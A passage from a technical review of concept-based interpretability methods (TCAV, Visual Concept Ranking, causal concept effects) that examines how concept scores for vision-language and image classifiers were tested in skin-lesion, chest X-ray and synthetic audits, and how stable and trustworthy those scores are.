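The models are small and old. Gao and colleagues built OpenFlamingo-4B in 2023 from a 3-billion-parameter language model and a frozen CLIP image encoder. Without further training, it answered 45% of the questions in VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs. On deciding whether memes were hateful, its area under the ROC curve was 0.52, close to chance. Fine-tuning gave it a clear rule for the benchmark, but one block near the output learned that rule in five passes over 400 drawings. This is about the easiest kind of dependence for a gradient at the last block to detect. The CLIP encoder may also have helped the method, since a model that receives images through CLIP probably represents many concepts in a form that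 CLIP-based labels fit well.

Most importantly for the comparison with interventions, Janizek and colleagues didn't ablate the directions they had ranked. They measured true effects by changing the image, so a score could disagree with an effect for two reasons. The direction may not represent the feature, or the direction may be fine and the gradient may poorly predict what happens when the feature disappears completely. Removing v_k from the activation and recomputing the answer would help tell these apart. If ablation matched the measured effect where the gradient had missed it, the linear estimate would be the problem, and if ablation missed it too, the direction would be suspect. At the last block this test would have taken very little computation, because only the normalisation and the logits need to be recomputed after the edit.

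## Gradient-ranked concepts in skin and chest images, checked by editing images

After the synthetic drawings, Janizek and colleagues applied their ranking to photographs of skin lesions. They started from a puzzling result with GPT-4o, a commercial vision-language model.

### Example images that helped one group and hurt another

Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, asked GPT-4o whether lesions in the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset, all diagnosed by biopsy, were benign or malignant. They compared F1 scores for light skin and dark skin (types I–II and V–VI on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale). F1 combines the share of malignant lesions that a model identifies with the share of its "malignant" answers that are correct. When the researchers added labelled example images to the prompt, GPT-4o's F1 score rose for dark skin and fell for light skin, whether the examples showed dark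 skin, light skin or equal numbers of both.

The test set had only 104 images, split evenly between the groups. A quarter were malignant, which leaves 13 malignant lesions per group, so a single lesion changes the share caught by about 8 percentage points. Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted malignancy about 20 points more often for dark skin than for light skin, and examples narrowed the gap a little. GPT-4o, by contrast, had almost no such gap without examples and one of about 10 points with them.

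Visual Concept Ranking requires gradients, which users of these commercial models can't get, so Janizek and colleagues looked for an open model with the same pattern and found one in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. They repeated the test on it with three different draws of example images. Two models can show the same pattern for different reasons, so an explanation for OpenFlamingo only suggests what might explain GPT-4o.

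### Four rankings and two misleading labels

They ranked concepts separately for light and dark skin, with and without example images in the prompt. Within each ranking, the examples stayed fixed and only the final image changed, so each score is specific to one combination of model and prompt. The word list combined common English words with clinical terms for skin conditions.

"Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) stood out among the concepts that raised the log-probability of "malignant". At least one of them was significant in every ranking except the one for light skin with examples.

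Neither label was right, as the images most strongly associated with both concepts showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The regression relies only on CLIP scores, so the direction for "tattoo" depends on whatever makes those scores vary. In lesion photographs, that is apparently pen ink. The same word could yield a different direction on holiday photographs.

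Looking at the top images is a sensible check, but its value depends on how they are selected. Janizek and colleagues selected the "most activating" chest radiographs by CLIP score, which shows what CLIP associates with a word. The direction fitted in OpenFlamingo may detect something different. Sorting the images by a·v, the amount of the direction in each activation, would show what the direction detects. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* that neither CLIP similarity nor inspection by eye measures whether a concept's description is faithful.

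Janizek and colleagues predicted from the rankings and the images that adding blue or purple marks would raise the log-probability of "malignant" on dark skin with either prompt, but on light skin only with the prompt that had no examples. The rankings alone were weak evidence for the light-skin prediction, because a word can pass the significance threshold in one ranking and narrowly miss it in another with almost the same score.

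### Purple dots on skin without lesions

For the test, they used Google's Gemini 3 to generate close-up images of light and dark skin without lesions. They drew four dots of the same dark purple, each 30 pixels in radius, at random places on each image. They also made ten versions of every image by slightly rotating, shifting and cropping it.

The design crossed skin type with the presence of dots, and they ran it with both prompts. The prompt without examples still contained two lines of text, one calling a lesion benign and one calling a lesion malignant, to set the format. The other prompt added 16 labelled photographs, 4 malignant and 12 benign, balanced across the two skin groups. For each combination of skin type and prompt, they measured

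Δ = mean log p("malignant") with dots − mean log p("malignant") without dots

and estimated its standard error by resampling.

The results matched the prediction. The dots raised the log-probability on dark skin with both prompts, but on light skin only with the prompt that had no examples. Janizek and colleagues plot these changes but don't state their sizes in the text, so it is hard to judge how much the ink matters in practice. A change of 0.05 would raise the probability of "malignant" by about 5% of its value, while a change of 0.7 would double it. Failing to detect an effect on light skin also doesn't show that the effect is smaller there than on dark skin. Testing that requires the difference between the two values of Δ, with its own standard error. The standard errors are also too small if they treat the ten versions of an image as ten separate images.

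The dots may also have been a poor substitute for ink, because four dark purple spots on bare skin look a little like lesions or purpura. Adding brown dots to other copies of the images would show whether the colour matters, and drawing pen strokes beside real lesions would come closer to what dermatologists do. The experiment also measured only the log-probability of "malignant". An edit that makes the model more confident that the next word is a diagnosis could raise the probabilities of both "malignant" and "benign" without favouring either. Measuring the difference between their log-probabilities would rule this out.

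Even a clean ink effect wouldn't fully explain the original puzzle. If ink had been a useful cue on light skin, losing it could have lowered performance there. But the dots affected dark skin both with and without examples, so ink can't explain the improvement unless the size of that effect changed. It's also unclear whether ink is a useful cue in this dataset, because every lesion was biopsied, whether or not it was malignant. Erasing the ink from the real photographs and recomputing performance for each group would test the explanation directly.

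Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example images may contain different amounts of ink on light and dark skin. Using only ink-free examples would test this explanation. It fits GPT-4o less well, since GPT-4o showed the same pattern when all the examples were of one skin type.

### Faces, scalps and wires

When OpenFlamingo-4B had example images in its prompt, the concepts that most lowered the log-probability of "malignant" included "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The top images for "neck" showed faces and necks, and those for "hair" showed scalps. Janizek and colleagues concluded that the model was responding to the body part shown. This would be hard to see in a saliency map, because the evidence is spread over most of the image.

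To test it, they placed patches of generated light skin on images of faces and scalps, and compared them with plain skin images. The log-probability of "malignant" was significantly lower on both backgrounds. They again plot the effect sizes without giving the numbers.

These edits changed much more of the image than the dots did. A face introduces eyes, clothing and a different camera distance, and the model might be less likely to predict "malignant" for any image that looks less like a clinical close-up. Hands or feet would have been a good control if they weren't among the top concepts. Janizek and colleagues write in their discussion that "identical lesions" received lower predictions on faces and scalps, but they say in describing their method that the generated images contain no lesions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would miss a melanoma on a scalp. Pasting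 the same malignant lesion onto a scalp and onto plain skin would test that risk.

The chest X-ray audit stopped before this stage. Janizek and colleagues prompted OpenFlamingo-4B to call radiographs normal or abnormal, using 200 of each from the CheXpert dataset, and ranked about 10,000 words. "Wiring" was among the top concepts, and its highest-ranked images showed pacemaker leads, heart monitor leads and, in one case, a heart-assist pump. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut, since a doctor had already considered patients with these devices ill.

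That is plausible, but they didn't erase the wires from any radiograph. Patients with pacemakers also tend to have other visible abnormalities, such as enlarged hearts, and a direction fitted to "wiring" scores may include those. The correlated shapes in the synthetic benchmark posed the same problem. The gradient usually gave the right sign there, but nobody has checked whether it did for the radiographs.

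### From an image property to an activation direction

A successful edit shows that a property of the image affects the answer. It doesn't show that the effect passes through the direction that the method ranked. Adding dots changes the activation by some vector Δa, which has a part along the concept direction v and a part perpendicular to it. To first order, the change in the score is

∇S(a)·Δa = (Δa·v)·s + contribution of the perpendicular part

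The first term can be positive, as the ranking implies, while the second provides nearly all of the effect. Suppose the dots raise the score by 0.50, but transferring only the component along "tattoo" from the dotted image to the plain one raises it by 0.05. The direction would then account for a tenth of the effect. Although it would have helped the researchers find a real dependence on ink, removing the direction from the model would do little to reduce that dependence. This measurement requires only the activations from the dot experiment.

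The edits also don't show how often the ranking is wrong. Janizek and colleagues tested three properties, which they chose by hand after looking at images, and all three had the predicted effect. Even if they had picked three concepts at random, rather than ones that made sense to them, three successes would be compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true success rate as low as 37%. As they acknowledge, earlier work had documented that dermatology models rely on ink, so someone could have proposed that test without the ranking.

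The predictions for faces and scalps were also fairly easy to satisfy. Given enough images, almost any large edit will shift a log-probability up or down, so a useless ranking would predict the direction correctly half the time. The ink prediction was harder to satisfy because it specified a pattern across two skin types and two prompts. Estimating an error rate would require drawing concepts at random from the top, middle and bottom of the list, writing down the expected effect of each, and then editing images for all of them. This would take a lot of work because each concept needs its own kind of edit.

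### Later audits of medical models

Interventions inside a model are easier to automate than image edits. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) intervenes this way on medical image models that take no text, so it bears only indirectly on vision-language models. Its method maps the image model's features linearly to those of BioMedCLIP, a biomedical contrastive model, and predicts named concepts from them. It then changes a concept's value and checks whether the prediction flips, which separates causal concepts from spurious ones. These flips show what the new concept-based classifier uses, and they apply to the original model only as far as the linear map preserves its reasoning.

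Sparse autoencoders allow similar tests within models that write radiology reports. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) pairs automatic labels for the features of one such model, MAIRA-2, with steering. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, went further and intervened on every shortlisted candidate. At each of four layers, they kept about 500 features whose mean activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then ablated each feature separately on 100 validation images and counted the errors in the new reports with GREEN, an automatic scorer. In RadVLM, a radiology model built on Qwen3-VL-8B, the results at layer 16 were as follows:

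| Type of error | Features whose ablation reduced it | Features whose ablation increased it |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 100 | 368 |
| Missed finding | 68 | 397 |
| Wrong location | 155 | 273 |
| Wrong severity | 450 | 14 |

It is unlikely that 450 of 500 features specifically cause severity errors. All the ablations are compared with the same 100 unedited reports. If those reports contained unusually many severity errors, almost any change in wording would reduce the number of errors. The feature counts also include any change in the mean, however small. Ablating features from outside the shortlist would show how much of the pattern comes from disturbing the model at all. The skin audit would benefit from the same kind of control.

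Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a control of this sort in a chest X-ray study, *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They worked with image regions instead of activation directions, and edited the images to establish which region mattered before scoring any explanation. For each question about a finding, they kept an image only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the region that experts had marked, and kept its answer when the editor changed the rest of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met all three conditions on only 2.3% of questions.

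They then tested 11 existing methods for highlighting the important region on six vision-language models. On one dataset, a gradient-weighted attention method had the highest overlap with the verified regions, at 39%. But it found 99.9% of the verified area with a precision of 39%, as highlighting nearly the whole image would. The overlap was 34% for Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, and 22% for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output.

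Much of the difference between gradients and occlusion depended on the cut-off used to turn a heat map into a box. At a fixed cut-off, integrated gradients overlapped with the verified regions by 13% and occlusion by 20% across all three datasets. After Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each method, both reached about 26%.

Their own method, MedFocus, covers named anatomical regions such as the heart or a lung and measures the drop in the log-probability of the model's original answer. It reached 38% on average. Covering the region it selected lowered the answer's probability far more than covering an equally large region elsewhere, so the drop wasn't just an effect of blacking out part of the image. Its advantage over the other methods was largest on ImaGenome, the dataset that supplied its list of anatomical regions, at 54% against 39%. On VinDr-CXR, which didn't supply the list,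 it scored 15% and occlusion 14%.

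## How stable concept scores are across examples and averaging rules

Each ranking in the skin and chest audits came from one set of probe images and one rule for averaging over them. A different set or rule can change a concept's score even though the model stays the same.

### One concept, four scores

Suppose a probe set has four images, and the task score's sensitivities to stripes on them are +3, −1, −1 and −1. Four common rules give four different impressions:

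| Rule | Result | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | Stripes are irrelevant |
| Share of positive values | 25% | Stripes mostly count against the answer |
| Mean absolute value | 1.5 | Stripes matter |
| Maximum | 3 | Stripes strongly favour the answer |

The signed mean, which Janizek and colleagues use, estimates the average effect of adding the same small amount of stripes to every image. It can be zero either because the concept has no effect on the model's output or because its effects on different images cancel out. The TCAV score is the share of positive values, so it doesn't reflect that the one positive effect is as large as the three negative ones together.

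The mean absolute value measures the size of the sensitivities but not their sign. Noise also inflates it. If every true sensitivity were zero and the estimates had normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, it would be about 0.8, so the right comparison is with random directions, not with zero. The maximum depends on a single image. Adding 96 images with a sensitivity of −1 to the set would leave the maximum at 3 but lower the signed mean to −0.96 and the share of positive values to 1%.

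Reporting the mean absolute value alongside the signed mean would reveal most cancellation. For example, a signed mean of 0 with a mean absolute value of 1.5 shows that large positive and negative scores cancelled, rather than that the scores were small. Cancellation is mainly a problem at earlier layers, because gradients at a language model's last block point in nearly the same direction for every image.

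### How many examples a direction needs

Concept sensitivities depend on the examples used to fit the concept vector. In TCAV, each new draw of random images gives a new vector. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) keep the concept images fixed, draw N random images many times, and add up the variances of the vector's components. They prove that under mild conditions this total falls in proportion to 1/N for large N. Concept sensitivity is a dot product with the vector, so its variance falls at the same rate.

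They tested this with N from 10 to 300, fitting 50 vectors at each value and repeating the whole procedure ten times. The models included image classifiers, text-only models, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. For CLIP, they paired photographs of zebras with the text "a photo of a zebra" and used the similarity between the two as the task score. With logistic regression as the classifier, they fitted these curves:

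| Model and layer | Variance of the vector | Variance of the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second stage | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.040/N + 0.0013 |
| ResNet-50, third stage | 5.58/N + 0.064 | 0.078/N + 0.0006 |
| CLIP, layer 4 | 6.72/N + 0.079 | 0.103/N + 0.0007 |
| CLIP, layer 8 | 4.81/N + 0.073 | 0.163/N + 0.0013 |

In LLaVA-1.5, the variance of the vectors also fell roughly as 1/N, though Wenkmann and Garreau give no fitted values. They took the vectors from layers 7 and 15 of the vision encoder and describe the output as image-text similarity. The test therefore gives little evidence about directions inside the language model or about the log-probability of a written answer.

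The constants in the middle column are larger than they look. According to the fitted curve for CLIP's layer 4, going from 10 random images to 300 reduces the variance about sevenfold, not thirtyfold, and at 300 the constant makes up nearly four fifths of what remains. In theory this constant should be zero. It probably appears because the 1/N law holds only for large N and logistic regression has not yet reached that range. For the difference of means the law is exact at every N:

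variance of the vector = (total variance of the random images' activations) / N

The fitted constants for that method in ResNet-50 were accordingly small, at 0.011 in the second stage and practically zero in the third. For a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible.

The concept images are a sample too. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both sets as random and derive the covariance matrix of the difference of means:

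C = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of random and concept images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of their activations. With 30 concept images, 3,000 random images and similar spreads, the concept images account for 99% of the variance, so collecting more random images would hardly reduce it. The usual TCAV procedure redraws only the random images, so its repeated runs don't measure the uncertainty due to the choice of concept images. In separate experiments on several kinds of model, including CLIP, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept images and found that larger sets generally gave more stable vectors and sensitivities.

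### Why a count of signs stays noisy

The TCAV score has a constant of its own, which Wenkmann and Garreau attribute to what they call borderline points. These are images whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. If an image's true sensitivity is μ and its estimate has a standard error of τ, the estimate has the wrong sign with probability

Φ(−|μ|/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More examples shrink τ, which soon settles the sign for most images. But if μ is exactly zero, the sign remains a coin flip however many examples there are, and if μ is merely tiny, settling it takes a very large number.

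Averaging over more images doesn't remove this noise, because all the images share one concept vector and their signs can flip together. If a tenth of the zebra photographs are borderline and always flip together, the TCAV score can change by 10 percentage points between draws, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

The constants in the table correspond to standard deviations of only 2 to 4 points, which would rarely change a conclusion. The problem was worse with the hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV software. With that loss, the constant at CLIP's layer 8 was 0.0183, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. Borderline images may not fully explain the hinge-loss results, because the vectors themselves still varied at high N in ResNet-50's second stage. Their variance levelled off at about 0.49, compared with 0.10 for logistic regression.

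The signed mean doesn't have this weakness, because an image whose sensitivity fluctuates around zero contributes almost nothing to it. For the TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over several independent runs, which divides the variance by the number of runs. When they split a fixed pool of 2,000 random images into more, smaller sets, the average score varied less.

### Replacing the count with a smooth function

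Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that splitting the pool of examples makes every vector noisier and pulls the score towards 50%. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when one vector uses all the examples. The estimate then has the right sign 98% of the time, but if the same examples are split over ten runs, each run's estimate has the right sign only 74% of the time. Averaging over the runs gives a steadier score, but it understates how consistently the concept helps.

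They propose using all the examples for one vector and giving each image a graded vote instead of a 0 or a 1. For a given image, the estimated sensitivity s follows a normal distribution around the true value μ with variance

τ² = ∇S(a)ᵀ C ∇S(a)

where C is again the covariance matrix of the concept vector. If all values of μ are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that μ is positive, given the estimate, is Φ(s/τ). An image with s = 0.2 and τ = 0.4 thus contributes 0.69, whereas the ordinary count would give it a full vote. The general score averages these votes over the M images of the class:

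score = (1/M) · Σ Φ(κ · sᵢ/τᵢ)

The parameter κ sets how steep the function is. A value of 1 gives the probability just described, and as κ grows the score approaches ordinary TCAV.

A second choice of κ reproduces the expected result of R separate runs. Splitting the examples among the runs multiplies the variance of each sensitivity by R, so a single run gives a positive sign with probability Φ(μ/(τ√R)). The smooth vote, averaged over new draws of the examples, is Φ(κμ/(τ√(1 + κ²))). The two are equal for every μ if κ = 1/√(R − 1), which is 1/2 for five runs. Under the normal model and given the pooled vector, the smooth vote with this κ equals the multi-run score averaged over the possible splits of the examples, so it has the same mean without the noise from any one split.

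The benefit is clearest for an image whose true sensitivity is zero. The formulas of Schnoor and colleagues give these variances:

| Score for a neutral image | Variance |
|---|---|
| TCAV with one vector | 0.250 |
| TCAV averaged over five runs | 0.050 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1/2 | 0.032 |

Matching the five runs with a smooth function reduces the variance by about a third. None of these figures depends on the number of examples, because s and τ shrink together as the sample grows and their ratio stays just as random. With κ = 1, the vote of a neutral image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 in one draw out of ten. If the slope stayed fixed as τ shrank, the noise would gradually disappear, but the score could no longer be interpreted as a probability.

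Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs with a classifier built on ResNet-18, using ten visual attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn vectors per setting. The version matched to five runs had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. Each smooth score put the concepts in nearly the same order as its hard-count counterpart, with rank correlations close to 1.

The choice of comparison images made more difference. A direction fitted to all the photographs partly reflects which species tend to have the attribute. When the researchers instead compared birds of the same species with and without the attribute, the share of images with a positive sensitivity sometimes changed considerably. Smoothing accounts for uncertainty about a direction, but it can't correct a direction that represents something other than the attribute.

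It also doesn't settle which averaging rule to use. In the four-image example, α-TCAV with κ = 1 gives 37% if every standard error is 1, and 25% if every standard error is 0.1. With enough examples, a sensitivity of +0.01 counts as much as one of +3. The method therefore improves the estimate of how often a concept helps, but not the estimate of how much it helps.

### Layers, entangled concepts and position

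Even a perfectly stable score applies to one layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, ask when concept vectors at two layers, v₁ and v₂, have the same effect on an image classifier. If f is the part of the network between the layers, the requirement for every input is

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

They prove that this can hold only if f is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step of v₁. Real networks are very unlikely to satisfy that condition. By the chain rule, the sensitivity at the earlier layer equals the later layer's gradient times Jv₁, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Because J differs from image to image, no single v₂ can match Jv₁ for every image.

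In Nicolson and colleagues' experiments on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, the TCAV score for crosses was positive at one layer and negative at the next for the class "solid red squares", although the concept vectors recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, stripes raised the scores for tiger and leopard at a late layer but had no clear effect at earlier ones. Complete disagreement between layers was rare. For 14% of the concept and class pairs in ResNet-50, and 23% in the synthetic data, results from at least a quarter of the layers conflicted with those from the rest. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting vectors at several layers, which would also be a sensible check on a vision-language audit that uses only the last block.

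Nicolson and colleagues' second recommendation concerns entangled concepts. They trained a classifier on images in which only triangles could be red, then scored concepts for the class "striped triangles". Red received a high TCAV score, although colour was not part of the definition, and the vectors for red and triangle had become more similar. They call the score misleading because the model classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly. That shows the model can recognise the class without red, but it doesn't rule out an influence from red. Since only triangles were red in training, it would be reasonable for red to raise the class score slightly, and this would cause no errors. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the class score would show whether red has this effect.

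One suggested check is to compare the cosine similarities between concept vectors with the expected relations between the concepts. Vectors for opposite concepts should not be similar, and vectors for unrelated concepts should be close to perpendicular. Some overlap exists by construction, since the vector for red also pointed away from blue and green.

The third recommendation is to check whether a vector depends on position. Convolutional networks keep a grid of activations, so the vector's length at each grid cell shows which parts of the image it covers. Vectors fitted to stripes on the left had most of their length on the left. For a classifier trained to find striped triangles on the left, these vectors gave high TCAV scores, while vectors for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors. An activation at the last text token has no such grid, but one could run a similar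 test by fitting a separate direction for each image location.

### A plausible score from a poor vector

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a melanoma classifier. The classifier, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on skin photographs, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. For each clinical concept, such as irregular streaks, they used 70 labelled images and 30 different sets of comparison images. With random comparison images, the vectors recognised the concepts with an accuracy of 50–65%, where 50% is chance. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with comparison images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

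Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the TCAV scores were not interpretable for either set of vectors. The scores were similar for both sets and largely consistent across layers, and the irregular features that worry dermatologists scored high for malignancy. Someone who saw only these scores could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the same features a doctor would.

The more accurate vectors were also flawed. The vector for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, probably because both used the same comparison images. Repeating the runs did not protect against accidental properties of the positive images, because all 30 vectors for a concept used the same 70. Any such property would push every run in the same direction and make the score look significant.

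An attacker can also exploit the choice of comparison images. With a difference of means, the vector is the concept mean minus the comparison mean, so someone who controls the comparison activations can make it point anywhere. The 2025 paper by Schnoor and colleagues presents an attack that uses this. The attacker chooses, for each class, whether the scores should become more positive or more negative. An optimiser then searches for a concept vector w whose product with the class's activations has the desired sign for as many of them as possible. A sigmoid replaces the count of signs so that the optimiser has a gradient to use.

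In a test of the attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two choices of target signs produced different distributions of concept sensitivity for the same three classes at the same layer. The TCAV scores changed too, although the network's weights did not. The attack is a worst case because it operates on activations, and an attacker would still need real images that produce them. But it shows that a published score means little without the comparison images used to compute it. For Visual Concept Ranking, the corresponding choices are the probe images and the contrastive model that labels them.

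### Reading a concept and removing it

How the vector is computed matters as well as which examples go into it. If d is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, unpenalised regression returns a vector proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹d

The regression vector and the difference of means generally point in the same direction only if the activation numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally. A difference in scale alone can make them diverge. In a two-dimensional simulation, Pahde and colleagues stretched the axis that carried the concept by a factor of 1,000. The regression weight on that axis shrank in proportion, and the regression vector turned away from the concept, while the difference of means still pointed along it. Wenkmann and Garreau report that different fitting methods gave very similar vectors in their own experiments, so the size of the gap depends on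 the data and the penalty.

The earlier example shows how this affects ablation. In that example, the activation was (stripes + brightness, brightness) and the score was the sum of the two numbers. An image with 1 unit of stripes and 2 units of brightness has the activation (3, 2) and a score of 5. Without the stripes, the activation would be (2, 2) and the score would be 4, so the true effect of removing them is −1.

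| Direction | Concept sensitivity | Activation after projection | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression weights, (1, −1) scaled to length one | 0 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | −3 |

Projecting out the regression direction lowers one number and raises the other, which makes the stripes undetectable to the regression but leaves the score unchanged. Projecting out the difference of means removes the stripes, but also removes 2 units of brightness that happened to lie on the same axis.

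Neither direction is wrong, but they have different uses. The regression weights measure how much of the concept is present, and the difference of means describes how the activation changes when the concept appears. An accurate edit needs both:

a → a − (w·a / w·d) · d

In the example, this subtracts 1 × (1, 0) and correctly gives (2, 2). The matching gradient estimate, the amount measured by w times the gradient along d, is also −1.

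This fails if the concepts occur together. If striped images are half a unit brighter on average, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5). The combined edit then leads to (1.5, 1.5) and lowers the score by 2, twice the true effect, because it removes half a unit of brightness along with the stripes. The gradient estimate is also −2. Because the gradient and the ablation use the same directions, they agree perfectly but are both wrong about stripes. Their agreement supports the linear approximation but doesn't show that the direction represents the concept.

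## Concept gradients tested against edited images and text

A gradient and an ablation can use the same faulty direction, so testing either one requires changing the input itself. Three studies between 2019 and 2022 did this by recolouring bars, rewriting restaurant reviews, and altering the texture of clothes and the contrast of microscope images. Two tested image classifiers and one tested text classifiers, but none tested a vision-language model. Later work has changed how the results of all three should be interpreted.

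### Setting a concept instead of observing it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat an image I as the product of its concepts and some random variation. For a yes-or-no concept C, such as "contains a car", and a classifier output f(I), they define the causal concept effect as

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The do-notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that someone sets the concept to 1 or 0 and leaves the other concepts as they were. Without the do, the formula becomes

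E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

which compares images that happen to contain a car with images that happen not to. If bicycles mostly appear in photographs with cars, a bicycle classifier will show a large observed difference for cars even if erasing the cars would change nothing.

The effect depends on how the images are produced. Pasting the same car onto every street produces different images than photographing streets that had cars on them, and may have a different effect. The definition also assumes that one concept can change without changing others, which is false for mutually exclusive concepts.

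### A colour that the classifier ignored

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV with exact effects in small image classifiers trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They drew each image as a single red or green bar, so they could measure colour's effect by redrawing each test bar in the other colour and averaging the change in output.

In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the classifier learned to ignore colour, so the true effect of colour was zero. Its TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum. Four other datasets gave these results:

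| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Observed difference | TCAV score | Estimate from decoder | Estimate from encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The observed difference comes mostly from the dataset. In the first row, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so any accurate classifier will answer "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars, whether or not it uses colour. The same calculation gives differences of 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 for the other rows, close to the reported values.

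TCAV scores and effects are on different scales, since a neutral TCAV score is 0.5. The scores in the table rise roughly with the true effect, but the classifier that ignored colour in the 90/10 dataset scored 1.0, while one with a true effect of 0.47 scored 0.96. A user couldn't tell from these scores which of the two classifiers relies on colour.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation is responsible, and a small example shows how it could give colour a high TCAV score. Suppose an activation has one number for orientation and one for colour, and the output depends only on orientation. In the 90/10 dataset, the difference of means between red and green bars is (0.8, 1), so moving along it also makes a bar more horizontal. The sensitivity is then positive on every image, and the TCAV score is 1. With a 60/40 split, the difference is (0.2, 1), and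 the sensitivity is about a third as large when both directions are scaled to unit length. The score is still 1 because it measures only how often the sensitivity is positive.

TCAV can also give an irrelevant concept a significant score when that concept isn't correlated with the label. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with colour independent of orientation. Their classifier identified the orientation of every test bar correctly, yet the TCAV score for colour was significant at two of the three layers. The colour sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation, and their sign changed between layers. When they refitted the concept directions on resampled data, the scores of irrelevant concepts tended to be close to 0 or 1 instead of 0.5.

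Visual Concept Ranking averages the sensitivities, which avoids such extreme scores but does not prevent correlated concepts from being mixed. The amount of mixing depends on how the direction is fitted. In the shifted-data test on OpenFlamingo, ridge directions usually gave the right sign despite a strong correlation.

### Estimating the effect with a generative model

Photographs are harder to redraw than bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder network generates an image from a code, a class label and a concept label.

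The first estimate uses only the decoder to generate two images from the same random code and class label, one with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's outputs. The second encodes a real image, flips its concept label, decodes the result, and compares the classifier's outputs on the new and original images.

On the bars, the decoder estimate was within 0.05 of the true effect. The other estimate was about half the true effect or less in the three datasets where colour mattered, possibly because the code for a real image still contains traces of the old colour, so flipping the label changes the drawing too little. On photographs of bathrooms and showers onto which the researchers had pasted an object, the true effects ranged from 0.13 to 0.69, and the decoder estimate's largest error was about 0.06.

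They had no exact effects to compare with for photographs of celebrities, so they used another image generator, StarGAN, as the reference when measuring how blonde hair affected a gender classifier. The estimates agreed well, but two generators can share a fault, such as changing the make-up along with the hair.

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for such cases. A concept assigned at random should have no effect, and a concept identical to the class label should have a large one. On coloured digits, the effects were 0.003 and 0.152, out of a possible 0.2. Failing either check would discredit the generator, but passing both doesn't show that it changes only the intended concept.

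Researchers can now use general-purpose image editors instead of training a generator for each dataset, but they still need to check what an edit changes besides the intended concept.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

People can rewrite a short text more precisely than most software can edit a photograph. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used this to build *CEBaB*, a benchmark for text-only sentiment classifiers. They paid people to edit the comments about food, service, ambiance or noise in 2,299 restaurant reviews and leave everything else alone. For example, an editor might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint but keep the existing complaint about the waiter.

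The result was 15,089 texts. Five people checked what each text said about each aspect, and a majority agreed that the editor had achieved the goal in 99% of the edits. Five people also gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars.

The benchmark measures effects on single reviews. For each pair of texts that differ in one aspect, the true effect is the difference between the classifier's two vectors of class probabilities. Averaging over pairs shows how much each aspect affects the classifier's predictions overall. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to predict star ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised its predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, compared with 1.84 in the human ratings. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98, so BERT gave service more weight than readers did.

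To turn TCAV into an estimate of an effect, Abraham and colleagues skipped the count of signs and used the directional derivative of each class's output. They passed it through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. They compared it with six other methods:

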